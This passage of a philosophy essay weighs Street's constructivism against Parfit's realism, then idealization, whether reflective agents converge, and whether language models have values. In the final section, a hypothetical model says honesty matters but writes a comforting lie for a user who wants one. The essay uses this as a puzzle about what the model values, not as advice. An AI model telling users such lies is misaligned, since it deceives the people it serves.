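Parfit could answer that people have always meant something stronger. In *Responses* (2017), he finds this stronger sense even in Hume, who wrote of the "intrinsic worth and value" of objects and condemned our habit of preferring small goods now to greater ones later. Parfit concludes that Hume's real view differed from his official one. But a Humean can condemn the habit too, since most people who give in to it care about what they will lose.

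Even if ordinary speakers mean something stronger, nihilism doesn't follow immediately. People once thought of "up" as one direction throughout the universe. When they learned that it depends on where one stands, they did not conclude that nothing is up. Street can treat mattering in the same way. The comparison helps her only if her account of mattering keeps what people wanted from the idea, and Parfit thinks it loses the most important part.

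### Convictions that cannot be mistaken

In his published response, which Katzke quotes, Parfit argues that if Street were right, "our deepest values would cease to be convictions." A conviction can be correct or mistaken. On her theory, he says, we can be mistaken about what is useful as a means but not about what is valuable in itself.

Street tried to show otherwise by adding a third creature to the first two, one of which values only survival and the other only death. The third creature values its own survival and that of its offspring, which depend on it for food. Street says the creature is right to value its own survival, judged by its concern for its offspring. Parfit answers that this shows only that the creature's survival is useful to its offspring. Katzke agrees that the example fails but thinks Parfit generalises too quickly, because values can clash without one being a means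 to the other. For example, a creature could not consistently value both its own death and the survival of every creature.

That example shows a clash but doesn't show which value is mistaken. A better example is a man who thinks suffering is bad in itself, whatever creature undergoes it, but also thinks the suffering of fish doesn't matter. Neither judgment is about means. If the general judgment is more deeply his own, he is wrong about fish by his own standards, and wrong about what is bad in itself. So Parfit's claim is too strong as it stands.

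He is right, though, that nobody can be mistaken about all of their deepest values at once, if these fit one another and the facts. Whether they are still convictions depends on what else we expect of a conviction. Nora can still act on her concern for the sick, argue from it, suffer for it and discover that it conflicts with something else she believes, but she can no longer think that a coherent Caligula has overlooked something. Some people will feel that this changes very little. For others, including Parfit, thinking that Caligula had overlooked something was a large part of being convinced.

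Parfit also objects to the idea that a value can be true *for* someone. If we said that God's existence was true for theists and false for atheists, we would not be describing two ways of being true, even if all the atheists died out and it was true for everyone. Katzke replies that a value might be true for every possible agent, and that this could be a way of being true because it makes no sense to ask whether a value is true for something that isn't an agent. Kantians can use this reply, but Street can't, since she denies that agents must share any particular values. She would do better to reject the comparison. Whether God exists doesn't depend on who is asking, but some facts do relate things to particular creatures. Grass nourishes horses but not people, and we don't infer that it isn't really nourishing. If reasons are like nourishment, Parfit's example doesn't affect them. He thinks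 they aren't, but the example alone doesn't show this.

Reviewers of the exchange have been fairly sympathetic to Street. Andrew Sepielli, reviewing *Does Anything Really Matter?*, thinks she shows that an agent can be wrong about what they ought to do, though he adds that this is easy to show. He also defends her demand that realists explain, without appealing to our moral beliefs, why those beliefs are reliable. He doesn't think this demand is impossible to meet, since her own theory meets it and we can meet it for our perception of ordinary objects. A review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, Parfit's last book, complains that he gave most of his attention to Peter Railton and Allan Gibbard, his more conciliatory critics, and so avoided some more direct challenges.

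Street has the stronger argument about nihilism, because Parfit's conclusion needs a premise about mattering that she has reasons to reject. But Parfit may still be right that her view leaves out something valuable. Larry Temkin, another contributor, suggests a way to say this without calling her a nihilist. Sepielli reports that Temkin places many kinds of value between the very robust ones Parfit believed in and ones that are hardly better than nothing. Values that depend on minds, or that vary from one agent to another, could fall anywhere in between.

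### The charge of arbitrariness

Parfit thought that without moral truth, our decisions about how to live would be arbitrary. According to the profile *How To Be Good*, he thought we would be acting only on instinct and desire, as other animals do. Nora might put the worry more personally by saying that she could just as well have valued the opposite.

A choice is arbitrary in the ordinary sense if the person has no reason for it, as when she takes one of two identical tins from a shelf. Nora has a reason to bring a patient morphine, because he is in pain. She lacks a reason, from outside all her values, for having the values she has. She could have valued the opposite, but it doesn't follow that she could *just as well* have done so, since by her standards that would have been much worse. A cruel woman with the same parents might say it would have been much better, but on Street's theory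 there is no neutral position from which the two outcomes are equally good.

Constructivists can also ask why it bothers Nora that her values might have been different. Such a discovery matters to a person only if it bears on something else she values. Nora may care about not letting chance decide important questions, which is often a reasonable concern. A judge who learns that she gives longer sentences before lunch has reason to change what she does, because she thinks a sentence should depend on the crime. But a cellist who learns that she took up the cello only because the school had run out of violins need not care at all.

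Suppose that one of Nora's deepest wishes is to have values that are not accidents. Street cannot tell her to ignore it. But the wish gives her no reason to become cruel, because cruelty would be just as accidental. Nor does it give her a reason to stop valuing anything, because the wish is itself an accident of her education and temperament. It could make her slower to despise people whose upbringing gave them different values, if she also thinks that people don't deserve contempt for their bad luck.

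Realists also face a version of the charge. Julia Driver, whose view rests on what social beings share, objects that it is arbitrary to call pain bad without explaining why. Parfit answers that the most fundamental truths often have no further explanation. We may be unable to say why two and two must make four, but this gives us no serious reason to doubt it. Driver also thinks that any comfort we find in the idea that moral truths are necessary is an illusion. Parfit says that he wasn't looking for comfort and cannot see how torturing people for fun could fail to be wrong.

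His answer is fair, since every explanation stops somewhere. But, like Chappell's defence of realism, it leaves Nora lucky to have the right belief. The realist can add that she would have been mistaken if she had held the opposite belief, but a constructivist can't say this if all her other values had changed too.

### When a value depends on a theory of value

Learning where a value came from can still give someone a reason to abandon it. The simplest cases involve ordinary facts. A man distrusts a neighbouring family because his grandfather told him they once cheated his own family. If he finds out his grandfather made the story up, and nothing else supports the distrust, he has no reason to keep distrusting them.

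A belief in realism can support a value in the same way. A judge might think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering helps nobody. She hates to inflict it and has no wish for revenge, but she believes that justice requires it, whatever she or anyone else feels. If she comes to think that no such independent requirements exist, she has no reason left to override her pity. A colleague gives the same sentences because he cares, for its own sake, that cruel people should not prosper. He can give up realism and sentence exactly as before. The two judges seem to hold the same value, so we cannot tell whether it will survive from its content alone, without knowing what supports it.

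Love for one's child usually doesn't rest on a theory about independent truths, so it has no such support to lose. A mother gets up at night because her child is frightened. She may learn that natural selection favoured parents who got up, and that she would have loved a different baby if she had taken that one home from the ward. But her child is still frightened, and that was her reason for getting up. If she would have stayed in bed unless she thought an objective requirement justified getting up, we would doubt that she loved the child.

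Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, goes further and argues that even if we knew mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, they would not settle what to do. Suppose the mother became convinced that it is a mind-independent fact that parents ought to treat all children alike. She could accept this and still ask whether to leave her own child crying. Many realists will say that anyone who asks this hasn't understood the word "ought". But if Clarke-Doane is right, realism could not have given Parfit everything he wanted from it.

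In rare cases, the history of a value might even confirm it. Katzke imagines Gabe, a realist who thinks the right thing to do is whatever brings an evolutionary advantage. Learning that natural selection shaped his values gives Gabe no reason to think it led him away from moral truth. Katzke notes that realism may then be true for Gabe, which is awkward for Street. Gabe's case also shows how much the effect of such a discovery depends on what the person already values.

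Parfit seems to have held a value that depended on realism. He wrote that if normative truths turned out to be reducible to other kinds of truth, he and two earlier realists, Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross, would have "wasted much of our lives". In *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, Schroeder argues that he was wrong to think so. Schroeder's reasons are that *Reasons and Persons* was one of the century's most important contributions to thinking about how to live, that progress in such thinking is among the things that matter most, and that nobody who contributes that much to it has wasted his life. This argument requires that something matters and that progress is possible, but it doesn't require Parfit's account of what mattering is.

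Schroeder believes that we can explain in non-normative terms what it is for something to matter, but he calls himself conservative because he would drop this theory sooner than accept that nothing matters. A flamboyant theorist would keep the theory and give up the values. By this measure, Street is conservative about whether anything matters but rather flamboyant about Caligula, because she keeps her theory even though it implies that an ideally coherent Caligula could have reason to torture people for fun.

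Schroeder admits it is presumptuous to tell someone else what makes his life worthwhile. On Street's theory, what made Parfit's life worthwhile depends on Parfit's own values. If he wanted above all to find truths that hold whatever anyone cares about, and there are none, part of his work failed by his own standards. That failure would not undermine his concern about suffering, unless he cared about suffering only because he thought such truths required him to.

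### Attachment and loss

Even if our values survive our learning where they came from, we can still lose the people and things we value. In *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss* (2016), Street asks how someone could live fully aware that they will eventually lose everyone and everything they love, without despair, denial or numbness. She thinks we face this problem simply because we are agents. Anyone who values something can lose it, and a constructivist cannot take comfort in values that exist independently of anyone's attachments.

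Street looks for an answer in meditative traditions that question the boundary between oneself and others. If I am less sure where I end, my own losses may seem less absolute, and other people's troubles may concern me more. The Bates Student, a college newspaper, reports a talk in which she presented this idea as an alternative to objective values. Her example was Victoria, a hiker who has broken her leg. On Street's theory, a passer-by has no reason to help Victoria if his own values don't give him one. If he came to recognise himself in her, he would have a reason, without any need to posit a truth that binds him whatever he cares about.

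This idea is ambitious for a Humean because it comes close to the Kantian claim that every agent has reason to care about others. That would follow if every agent faced the same problem and concern for others were part of the only good solution. But it is doubtful that every agent faces this problem. The creature that values only its own death has nothing to fear from loss. Caligula may dread losing his power, but he could hardly accept a solution that requires him to feel his victims' pain as his own, since he would have to give up what he values most.

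People who are not at all like Caligula may also lose more from the cure than they gain. In *Attachment in the Wake of Impermanence*, Besser observes that Hume and Buddhists both deny that the self is metaphysically real, yet give very different advice about how to live. She offers a qualified defence of Hume's advice by pointing to the joys of attachment. A mother who was less attached to her child might grieve less if he died, but if she would also delight in him less while he lived, she may prefer to risk the grief. On Street's theory, she has no reason to choose otherwise unless peace of mind matters more to her.

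## Which values survive reflection, and whether there is one result

A mother who accepts that loving her child risks grief has examined her attachment and kept it. Other values survive reflection less well, and people lose them for a few familiar reasons.

### What reflection removes

Some values do not survive reflection because they rest on false beliefs, like distrust of a neighbouring family that depended on a story a grandfather invented. Others give way, under Street's rule about strength and centrality, to values that are more deeply the agent's own. For example, Alex's enjoyment of smoking may give way to the projects he plans for his seventies.

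People also mistake means for ends. A man saved for years because he feared poverty, and now that he is rich he still won't take a taxi in the rain. If he values money only for the security it brings, he may notice his mistake when he asks what the next thousand pounds is for. But people sometimes come to love something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means. If he now enjoys watching the balance grow, he is making no mistake, and reflection gives him no reason to stop.

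Values tend to survive reflection when people hold them for their own sake, when they don't depend on doubtful facts, and when many of the person's other values support them. For most people these include love of family and friends, a dislike of pain and some sense of fairness. But Street tests values by whether they fit together, and kind values do not always fit best. Caligula's cruelty passes this test, and even an ordinary person may have a humane value that fails because it conflicts with the rest.

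Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn grew up among slaveholders, and he believes that by helping Jim escape he is stealing from Jim's owner. His religion and nearly everyone he respects support this belief. His affection for Jim conflicts with it and is strong, but little else in his outlook supports that affection. If a value's centrality counts for more than its strength, Huck ought to turn Jim in. Better information may change this result, because his acceptance of slavery depends partly on false beliefs about black people, which his journey with Jim gives him reason to drop. But such information helps humane values only where cruelty or indifference depends on a mistake, and a slaveholder who had no false beliefs about his slaves and simply didn't care about them would have no such reason to change.

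### The actual self and the ideal self

Street asks what follows from the attitudes an agent actually has. Many other antirealists idealize the agent, asking what the agent would want if he or she knew all the relevant facts and perhaps were also calmer, more consistent or more imaginative. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the use of idealization in theories of well-being to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Henry Sidgwick, Rawls and Railton later developed similar accounts.

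The two approaches often agree, since both correct for ignorance. Carlsmith gives an example where they disagree. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her ideal self has read everything, her ideal self is an egoist, and a theory that takes her reasons from that self implies that she already has an egoist's reasons. On Street's test, the novel's effect is just another fact, like the effect of a blow to the head. Because she cares about other people, she has good reason not to read it. If she reads it anyway, her reasons will change along with her values, but it doesn't follow that she was wrong before.

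Street's approach looks worse when someone would love a thing he doesn't yet want. Sobel supposes that he has no desire to taste pineapple but would love it if he did. An idealizer can say that eating it would be good for him. Street can say that Sobel has reason to try it if he already values something it would serve, such as enjoying his food, as nearly everyone does. But imagine a man who has no interest in music or in discovering new pleasures, and who would come to love music after a year of listening. On Street's test he may have no reason to begin. He would later be grateful if someone had pushed him, but the altruist who became an egoist would also be grateful for having been pushed, so later gratitude can't make a change an improvement.

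### Enoch's question

David Enoch, who also raised the shmagency objection, asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks values depend on our attitudes should idealize those attitudes at all. Changing your watch's battery makes sense because a watch with a good battery is more likely to show the actual time. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, any reading would be correct, and a new battery could not make it more accurate. Similarly, informed desires would be worth consulting if they were a better guide to values that exist independently of them, but subjectivists deny that there are any such values.

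Subjectivists who idealize can reply that doing so gives more plausible answers. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would fail. Her actual desire gives the wrong answer about what is good for her, which an informed desire would correct. Enoch thinks a theory needs better support than this, because otherwise its defenders are just adjusting it until it yields the answers they already believe. He thinks subjectivism's original appeal comes from the idea that a person's good must be connected with the person as she is, which favours her actual desires. Subjectivists therefore have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, which give bad answers, and no good reason to rely on idealized ones.

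David Lewis suggested that idealization follows our ordinary practice, since people who are unsure whether they want something try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answers that people do this because they assume, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent value to detect. He allows that a subjectivist could admit this and openly propose to revise the way we think about value. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, because many leading subjectivists have proposed such a revision.

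Sobel's own answer is that a desire based on a misunderstanding is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it really is. The woman wants a marriage that she could never have with this man. Telling her what living with him would be like gives her facts, but not facts about what is good, so subjectivists can appeal to them without giving up their theory. Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order. They don't need a view about which flavour she ought to prefer, because they are only making sure that she tastes each one as it is. This also doesn't alienate her from her own good, because if she would love butter pecan, it suits her even if she has never thought of ordering it.

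This answer works well for information, but it justifies less idealization than many philosophers want. I could have an accurate forecast of what two lives would be like, want both, and still not know which to choose. The answer also doesn't justify requiring my ideal self to be calm or consistent. And a complete forecast may be impossible even in principle. Sobel had argued earlier that nobody could know what each of their possible first kisses would be like, because once they had experienced one, the rest would no longer be first kisses.

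Street answers Enoch differently. Someone who values an end is already committed to the means, whatever they turn out to be, so the facts matter because of the values she actually has, and she doesn't need to imagine a better self. But on Street's account too, the facts cannot settle a conflict between ends that an agent values for their own sake.

### Carlsmith's three problems

Carlsmith had long regarded idealizing subjectivism as roughly the best available theory of value. His doubts about it concern indeterminacy, circularity and passivity. He begins by contrasting people with Clippy. If Clippy's goal is written into its program, we can imagine making Clippy cleverer and check that the goal stays the same. People's final values aren't written down anywhere like that. Idealization is supposed to extract those values from a jumble of desires, habits and principles, so we can't choose a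 method of idealizing by asking whether it preserves them.

The indeterminacy is easiest to see in Carlsmith's story about a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. It says that this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that it can't explain further to someone with a human brain. In the story, Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies. He doesn't know whether the being has seen something precious or has simply turned into an alien, and he doubts that there is always an answer. Other versions of him who reached full information by, say, reading the same books in a different order might want something else entirely. If we can't work out what to want from facts alone, then the method of reflection must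 also include instructions, such as how much an elegant principle should count against a stubborn intuition, and these instructions already express values.

Letting each person choose her own method has two problems. She may be as divided about methods as about everything else, and she may choose badly, for example by picking a method that keeps her from ever learning certain facts. Telling her to use the method she *would* choose if she were idealized is circular, because we have not said how to idealize her. Carlsmith compares it to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to vote on the matter using the best procedure. Requiring that a method approve of itself doesn't help, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may well look back on the brainwashing as the moment she learned what matters. Adding more checks doesn't help either. If ten copies of a person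 think about each step for a thousand years, one can always ask why there were not a hundred copies, or why they did not think for longer.

The problem of passivity concerns how the ideal self decides what to do. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then acquires full information. By her own rule, she should now do whatever she would do. But she would try to do what she should, so she still has no answer. Carlsmith borrows a distinction between passive and active views from the philosopher Ruth Chang. This woman is passive because she treats her values as something to find out, but at some point she has to decide.

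Carlsmith concludes that people must partly choose what to value. They may treat their possible ideal selves as advisers, trusting them on some matters and ignoring them on others. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that even if it did, the friend would be free to reject that self and everything in himself that led to it.

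Carlsmith doesn't think every question is open in this way. Hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would want to eat bricks or torture cats, so it would be a mistake for him to spend his life on either. He has a real choice only where those selves disagree. Street could accept this and say that before he chooses, there is no fact about what he has most reason to do. But it is hard to say what guides the choice. If his existing values settle it, it was never open, and if nothing settles it, it seems as arbitrary as taking one of two identical tins from a shelf. Carlsmith admits that he has no full answer, but he observes that the person choosing, unlike the shopper, is not indifferent.

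### Two ways to settle a conflict

Even when an agent's values and all the facts are fixed, which values survive reflection can depend heavily on the method. For example, Elena is a violinist who values looking after her father (with a strength of 3), touring with an orchestra (4) and running the village choir (3). Touring conflicts with the other two because they keep her at home, but she can easily look after her father and run the choir.

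One rule is to keep the consistent set of values with the greatest combined strength. A and C have a combined strength of 6, against 4 for B, so Elena stays at home. Another rule is to settle each conflict in favour of the stronger value. B is stronger than either A or C alone, so she goes on tour. If B had a strength of 7, she would go on tour under both rules.

| Rule | Touring has strength 4 | Touring has strength 7 |
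|---|---|---|
| Keep the strongest consistent set | Father and choir (6 against 4) | Touring (7 against 6) |
| Settle each conflict for the stronger value | Touring | Touring |

Elena values all three things whichever rule she follows, just as Joe still valued both smoking and long life when he reasoned badly about them, so the nature of valuing doesn't decide between the rules. Each rule has a weakness. Keeping the strongest set requires adding strengths, which makes sense only if Elena cares more about touring than about the choir by some definite amount. Many people could rank their values without being able to say how much more they care about one than another. Settling conflicts one at a time requires only a ranking, but the result then depends on how she counts her values. If she thinks of her father and the choir as a single value, her life at home, that value has a strength of 6 and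 beats touring at 4, even though only her description of herself has changed.

Some results don't depend on the rule. A value that is stronger than all its rivals put together is also stronger than each of them separately, so it survives either way. If Elena's father were seriously ill and she cared about him more than about everything else combined, she would have reason to stay at home however she reflected. Street's theory gives clear answers in cases like this, but it needs a further rule when several moderate values oppose a fairly strong one.

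### When the order decides

Sometimes even a fixed rule is not enough to give one result. Suppose Elena later has a free year, with time for only one of three projects: writing a family history (A), restoring a boat (B) or teaching abroad (C). She compares them by how strongly she wants to do them, how many of her other values they support, and how long she has cared about them. Between any two projects, she prefers the one that is ahead on at least two of the three counts.

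| Count | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of desire | History | Boat | Teaching |
| Support from other values | Boat | Teaching | History |
| How long she has cared | Teaching | History | Boat |

The history outranks the boat on strength and time, the boat outranks teaching on strength and support, and teaching outranks the history on support and time. The overall ranking is therefore circular.

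If she first compares the history with the boat, she drops the boat, and then drops the history in favour of teaching. If she starts with the boat and teaching, she drops teaching and ends up writing the history. If she starts with teaching and the history, she drops the history and ends up restoring the boat. In each case, the project she leaves out of the first comparison survives.

This could not happen if each project had a single number for its strength, because numbers can't be ranked in a circle. Street might therefore fairly say that Elena's preferences are incoherent and that she has to revise them, but this doesn't tell her how. She can restore consistency by giving up any one of her three rankings. If she gives up ranking teaching above the history, the history comes first. If she gives up ranking the history above the boat, the boat comes first, and if she gives up ranking the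 boat above teaching, teaching comes first.

People's actual judgments also depend on the order in which they consider cases. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* describes a standard kind of experiment in which people judge several scenarios that have the same outcomes, such as one death or five, brought about in different ways. Their judgment of a given scenario can depend on which ones they have already considered. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports the same effect in legal decisions. Participants who heard a certain application first generally found it acceptable, while those who had already decided a case about depression tended to refuse it. The order hardly changed participants' views of the depression case.

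A person who learned she was subject to this effect could go through the cases again in every order. She might then trust the judgments that stayed the same, as most people's judgment of the depression case did. But a prejudice can be as steady as a well-founded judgment. Where her judgments changed with the order, she would know that the order had influenced her but not which order to prefer.

### Whether rational agents would agree

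The Australian philosopher Michael Smith expects rational people to agree, though this may seem a lot to hope for if even one person's values can lead to several results. *The Moral Problem* (1994) argues that when we say there is a reason to do something in certain circumstances, we mean that all fully rational agents would want it done in those circumstances. If such agents would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind we talk about. Smith is optimistic because moral argument often produces agreement, for example about slavery. He also thinks that part of being rational is trying to unify one's desires into a whole one can justify, and that people who do this will come closer to agreement.

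Street denies that reasons depend on agents agreeing in their values, and she denies that coherence would produce such agreement. Someone who started with Ann's values and made them fully coherent would still count blades of grass, only more systematically.

Nobody can test Smith's prediction on fully rational agents, so the evidence has to come from people. But people may agree because they began with similar values, because they reflect in similar ways, or because they have to live together. If one of these explains their agreement, we have little reason to expect the same agreement from an agent who differs from them in that respect.

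### Shared starting values

Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, defends a version of Humean constructivism in which the standpoint belongs partly to a society. He thinks that Street says too little about the history between our evolved feelings and our present values, and that she treats each agent too much in isolation. On his view, like money or the rules of football, values exist because people's practices sustain them, but no individual can abolish them by changing her mind. Kate Manne calls this kind of view "intersubjectivism".

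Shared premises explain much ordinary agreement. Maclure argues for legalising assisted dying from judgments that many people in his society already accept. They think competent patients may refuse treatment even if they will die without it, and that doctors may keep a dying patient unconscious to relieve pain. Two people who share these premises have a good chance of reaching the same conclusion, although Maclure concedes that shared premises often support more than one conclusion.

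Maclure also doubts that reflection alone produces moral change. Few Canadians would now defend the policy of taking Indigenous children from their families and forbidding them to speak their own languages at school. He attributes this change largely to the resistance of Indigenous peoples. Those who benefit from an unjust arrangement are good at finding justifications for it, and he thinks they seldom stop until someone opposes them. This weakens the support Smith can draw from the history of slavery. Rational argument helped end slavery, but so did revolts, escapes and war, and we can't tell from the eventual agreement that slavery was wrong how much argument would have achieved without them.

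People agree in this way only to the extent that they share a history. Maclure thinks an ideally coherent Caligula is conceivable but very unlikely, because everyone grows up among other people's moral expectations. This is reassuring about human beings, but it doesn't show that such a person would be mistaken if he existed, or that two societies with different histories would arrive at the same values.

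### A shared method

Perhaps people who begin with different values would still converge if they reflected in the same way. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested this with a computer model of reflective equilibrium. Each simulated agent begins with commitments about some of seven sentences, then alternately adjusts its theory and its commitments. The program scores the results by how well the theory accounts for the commitments (55 per cent), how simple and wide-ranging the theory is (35 per cent), and how close the commitments stay to the original ones (10 per cent).

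He illustrates the process with a smaller set of four sentences. The agent begins by accepting three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and nobody may push a man in front of the trolley to stop it. The fourth sentence is a simple principle: one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle fits the judgments about the judge and the pushing but forbids diverting the trolley. With these weights, the agent adopts the principle and gives up its judgment about diverting. It could also have kept the judgment and looked for a different theory, and another agent might reasonably do so.

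The main experiment used 26,000 randomly generated starting points and sets of arguments. Agents reached a full equilibrium, in which the theory covers exactly the agent's commitments and no other state scores higher, from 13,621 of these starting points. In about a quarter of these cases, a single starting point led to more than one equilibrium because the program broke ties at random. Freivogel then compared pairs of agents who faced the same arguments but started with different commitments. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one possible result, and the two results were the same in 648 of these pairs (27 per cent).

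Agreement looks more common on a less demanding measure, which is whether a pair's commitments can be combined without contradiction. Only 7 per cent of the pairs met it at the start, but 31 per cent did at the end. In a further test with 30 sets of arguments, Freivogel ran the model from every possible starting point. In a typical set, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and these had only 22 different end points. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views but no single view, since for every sentence in every set, some agents ended up accepting it and others denying it.

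Real people might come closer to agreement than these agents, because they can talk to one another and reconsider when they disagree. But the model also makes agreement too easy in some ways. All the agents accept the same background arguments and give the same weight to simplicity, both of which real people dispute. Freivogel also expects problems with more than seven sentences to have many more solutions. So a shared method can bring people's values closer together, but it is unlikely to lead everyone to the same set. A person with different priorities may also reasonably use a different method.

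### Living together

People can also agree on how to treat one another while continuing to value different things. Lenman (2012), in *Expressivism and Constructivism*, holds that a person reflects because her desires pull her in different directions and she has to make them coherent enough to act on. He thinks morality addresses a similar practical problem among people who share a society. On his account, a moral reason is roughly a consideration that we could all agree to be guided by, so far as we are reasonable.

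Lenman is an expressivist, so he thinks moral judgments express attitudes close to desires rather than beliefs about a separate realm of moral fact. When he says torture is wrong, he expresses a deep unwillingness to live under any rules that permit it. Anyone who wants to share a community with him has to deal with that unwillingness or persuade him out of it. Moral thinking is therefore answerable to other people, somewhat as science is answerable to observation. If we fail to find rules we can all live with, the failure may be a political catastrophe, but it doesn't mean we have overlooked a fact.

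Rawls hoped for agreement of this sort in his later work. He thought people with different religions and moral outlooks might each find reasons in their own outlook to accept the same principles of justice. Lohse (2023), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, studied when this would happen, using a modified form of the model Freivogel used. Each society had four moral doctrines and one set of political principles. Over 70,000 runs, agents accepted the principles 35 per cent of the time on average. When all four doctrines implied the principles, agents accepted them about 75 per cent of the time. When the doctrines had no logical connection with the principles, no agents accepted them.

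This suggests that tolerance is not enough, and that people need a positive reason within their own outlook to accept common rules. But Lohse's agents began with no political opinions, so they could have no other reason to accept the principles. Real people usually have some political opinions, such as a strong objection to being locked up without a trial, and these may lead them to accept fair rules whatever their religion teaches. Lohse proposes adding such judgments to later versions of the model.

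Lenman's account also depends on who counts as reasonable. Someone might propose that the rest of us defer to his superior wisdom, and might force us to if we refuse. Lenman thinks we have excellent reasons to refuse, but he says these are moral reasons, which don't follow from expressivism. We can act on them, but the would-be ruler, like Caligula with his army, may have no use for an agreement among equals.

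### Free parameters and compromise

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely that people would converge on what kind of future to build, even if they had great wealth and superintelligent advisers. They discuss this question in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

They argue that present agreement is a poor guide to whether people would agree after reflection. Nearly everyone wants more health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have as much of them as they can use, they will turn to what they want for its own sake. Someone who cares only about pleasure may then want everyone to live in undifferentiated bliss, while someone who cares about satisfying preferences may think that such people have hardly any preferences left to satisfy. People have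 also done very little moral reflection, and their values may move much further apart as they do more. Two walkers who set out from the same spot are close together after ten metres, whatever directions they chose, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of the practice. So even sincere agreement doesn't show that people reached it by reflecting.

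If moral realism is true, people might at least come to believe the same moral truths, although MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would act on them. If antirealism is true, there is no independent answer for people to converge on, and ethics has what they call "free parameters", points that neither logic nor the facts can settle. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and wanted only to maximise pleasure, could disagree about which experiences are best. People with other moral views would have to decide what makes a life go well, how to trade one good off against another, and how quickly the value of a good falls as people get more of it. Reflection itself also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give an intuition and how far to move from one's original views. With superintelligent help, each person might run billions of simulated reflections, but people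 who started with different views and used different methods could still reach different results.

This is a convincing argument against exact agreement, which matters to MacAskill and Moorhouse because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If they are right, even a small disagreement could lose a great deal of value. But people can live decently together with much less agreement than this. Two people may never settle how much pleasure is worth sacrificing for great art and still agree completely that torture is wrong. They only need values that overlap on questions like this, as most human values seem to. The many free parameters in ethics remove any guarantee that agents who began with very different values would come to agree about torture, but they do not show that human beings would come to disagree about it.

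MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not littering any more, and both will think the world has improved. Similarly, a majority who want a pleasant and fairly ordinary society could have the Milky Way, while a minority who want as much well-being as possible could have the other galaxies. Some groups could share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create a society whose members have both.

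Bargains are harder to find when two groups each want to use everything for their own specific purposes. People whose values look alike may then have less to offer each other. For example, two groups that care most about worshipping different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with a group that cares mostly about nature. Bargaining also gives people a motive to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. According to the Forethought essay, the future could lose most of its value if people carried out even a small proportion of such threats, at least on views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones.

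A compromise also reflects the power of those who make it. A moral view has no influence on the terms if nobody with power holds it, and some of those with the most at stake cannot take part. Chickens cannot bargain, and people who might exist in the future cannot object if nobody creates them. Their interests will count only if someone with bargaining power cares about them and still cares after reflection.

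## What trained AI systems value and how they revise it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, like people, may one day have bargaining power. On Street's theory, what such a system would have reason to do depends on its own values, so it matters whether it has any and what they are. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then trains it further to give answers that people or other models judge to be good. The model's trained starting values are the evaluative dispositions it has after this training, before any reflection of its own.

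### Whether a language model has a standpoint

Street's test for valuing is whether an agent with an end sees reason to take the necessary means. The test doesn't mention brains or feelings, so a machine could pass it in principle, but it is hard to tell what a machine takes to be a reason. With Alex, the smoker, we could ask whether he still planned and saved for his seventies. A chatbot has few long-term plans, so we have to look at the principles it states when asked, the options it picks in a test and what it does for its users. All of these may change with the wording of the request.

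Suppose a model states that honesty matters more than comfort, picks the honest option in a multiple-choice test, and then writes a comforting lie for a user who wants one. It might value honesty but fail to live up to it, as Alex may with his concern for his health. It might value comfort and have learned to talk about honesty. Or it might have no view, only a habit of answering each kind of request the way training rewarded. We can use Street's theory to work out what follows from a standpoint once we know what the standpoint contains, but in this case we don't know what it contains.

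Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a behavioural test for normative commitments that avoids searching for beliefs and desires inside the machine. A constraint is any fact about a system that makes it do worse at a task, such as a small memory or a misleading instruction. The experimenter picks a goal, changes the constraints and checks whether the system adapts its strategy to do as well as the new constraints allow. If it does, it has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards that goal, which Fleig-Goldstein argues is necessary and sufficient for a normative commitment to the goal.

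We can judge how strong a commitment is by the conditions under which an agent fails to keep it. Suppose one vegan eats meat if she is starving or if a restaurant serves nothing else, and another eats it only if she is starving. The second has the stronger commitment, because she gives way under only one of the two conditions that make the first give way. If a third vegan eats meat only to avoid offending a host, we can't rank her against the other two, because neither of them gives way under that condition and she doesn't give way under theirs.

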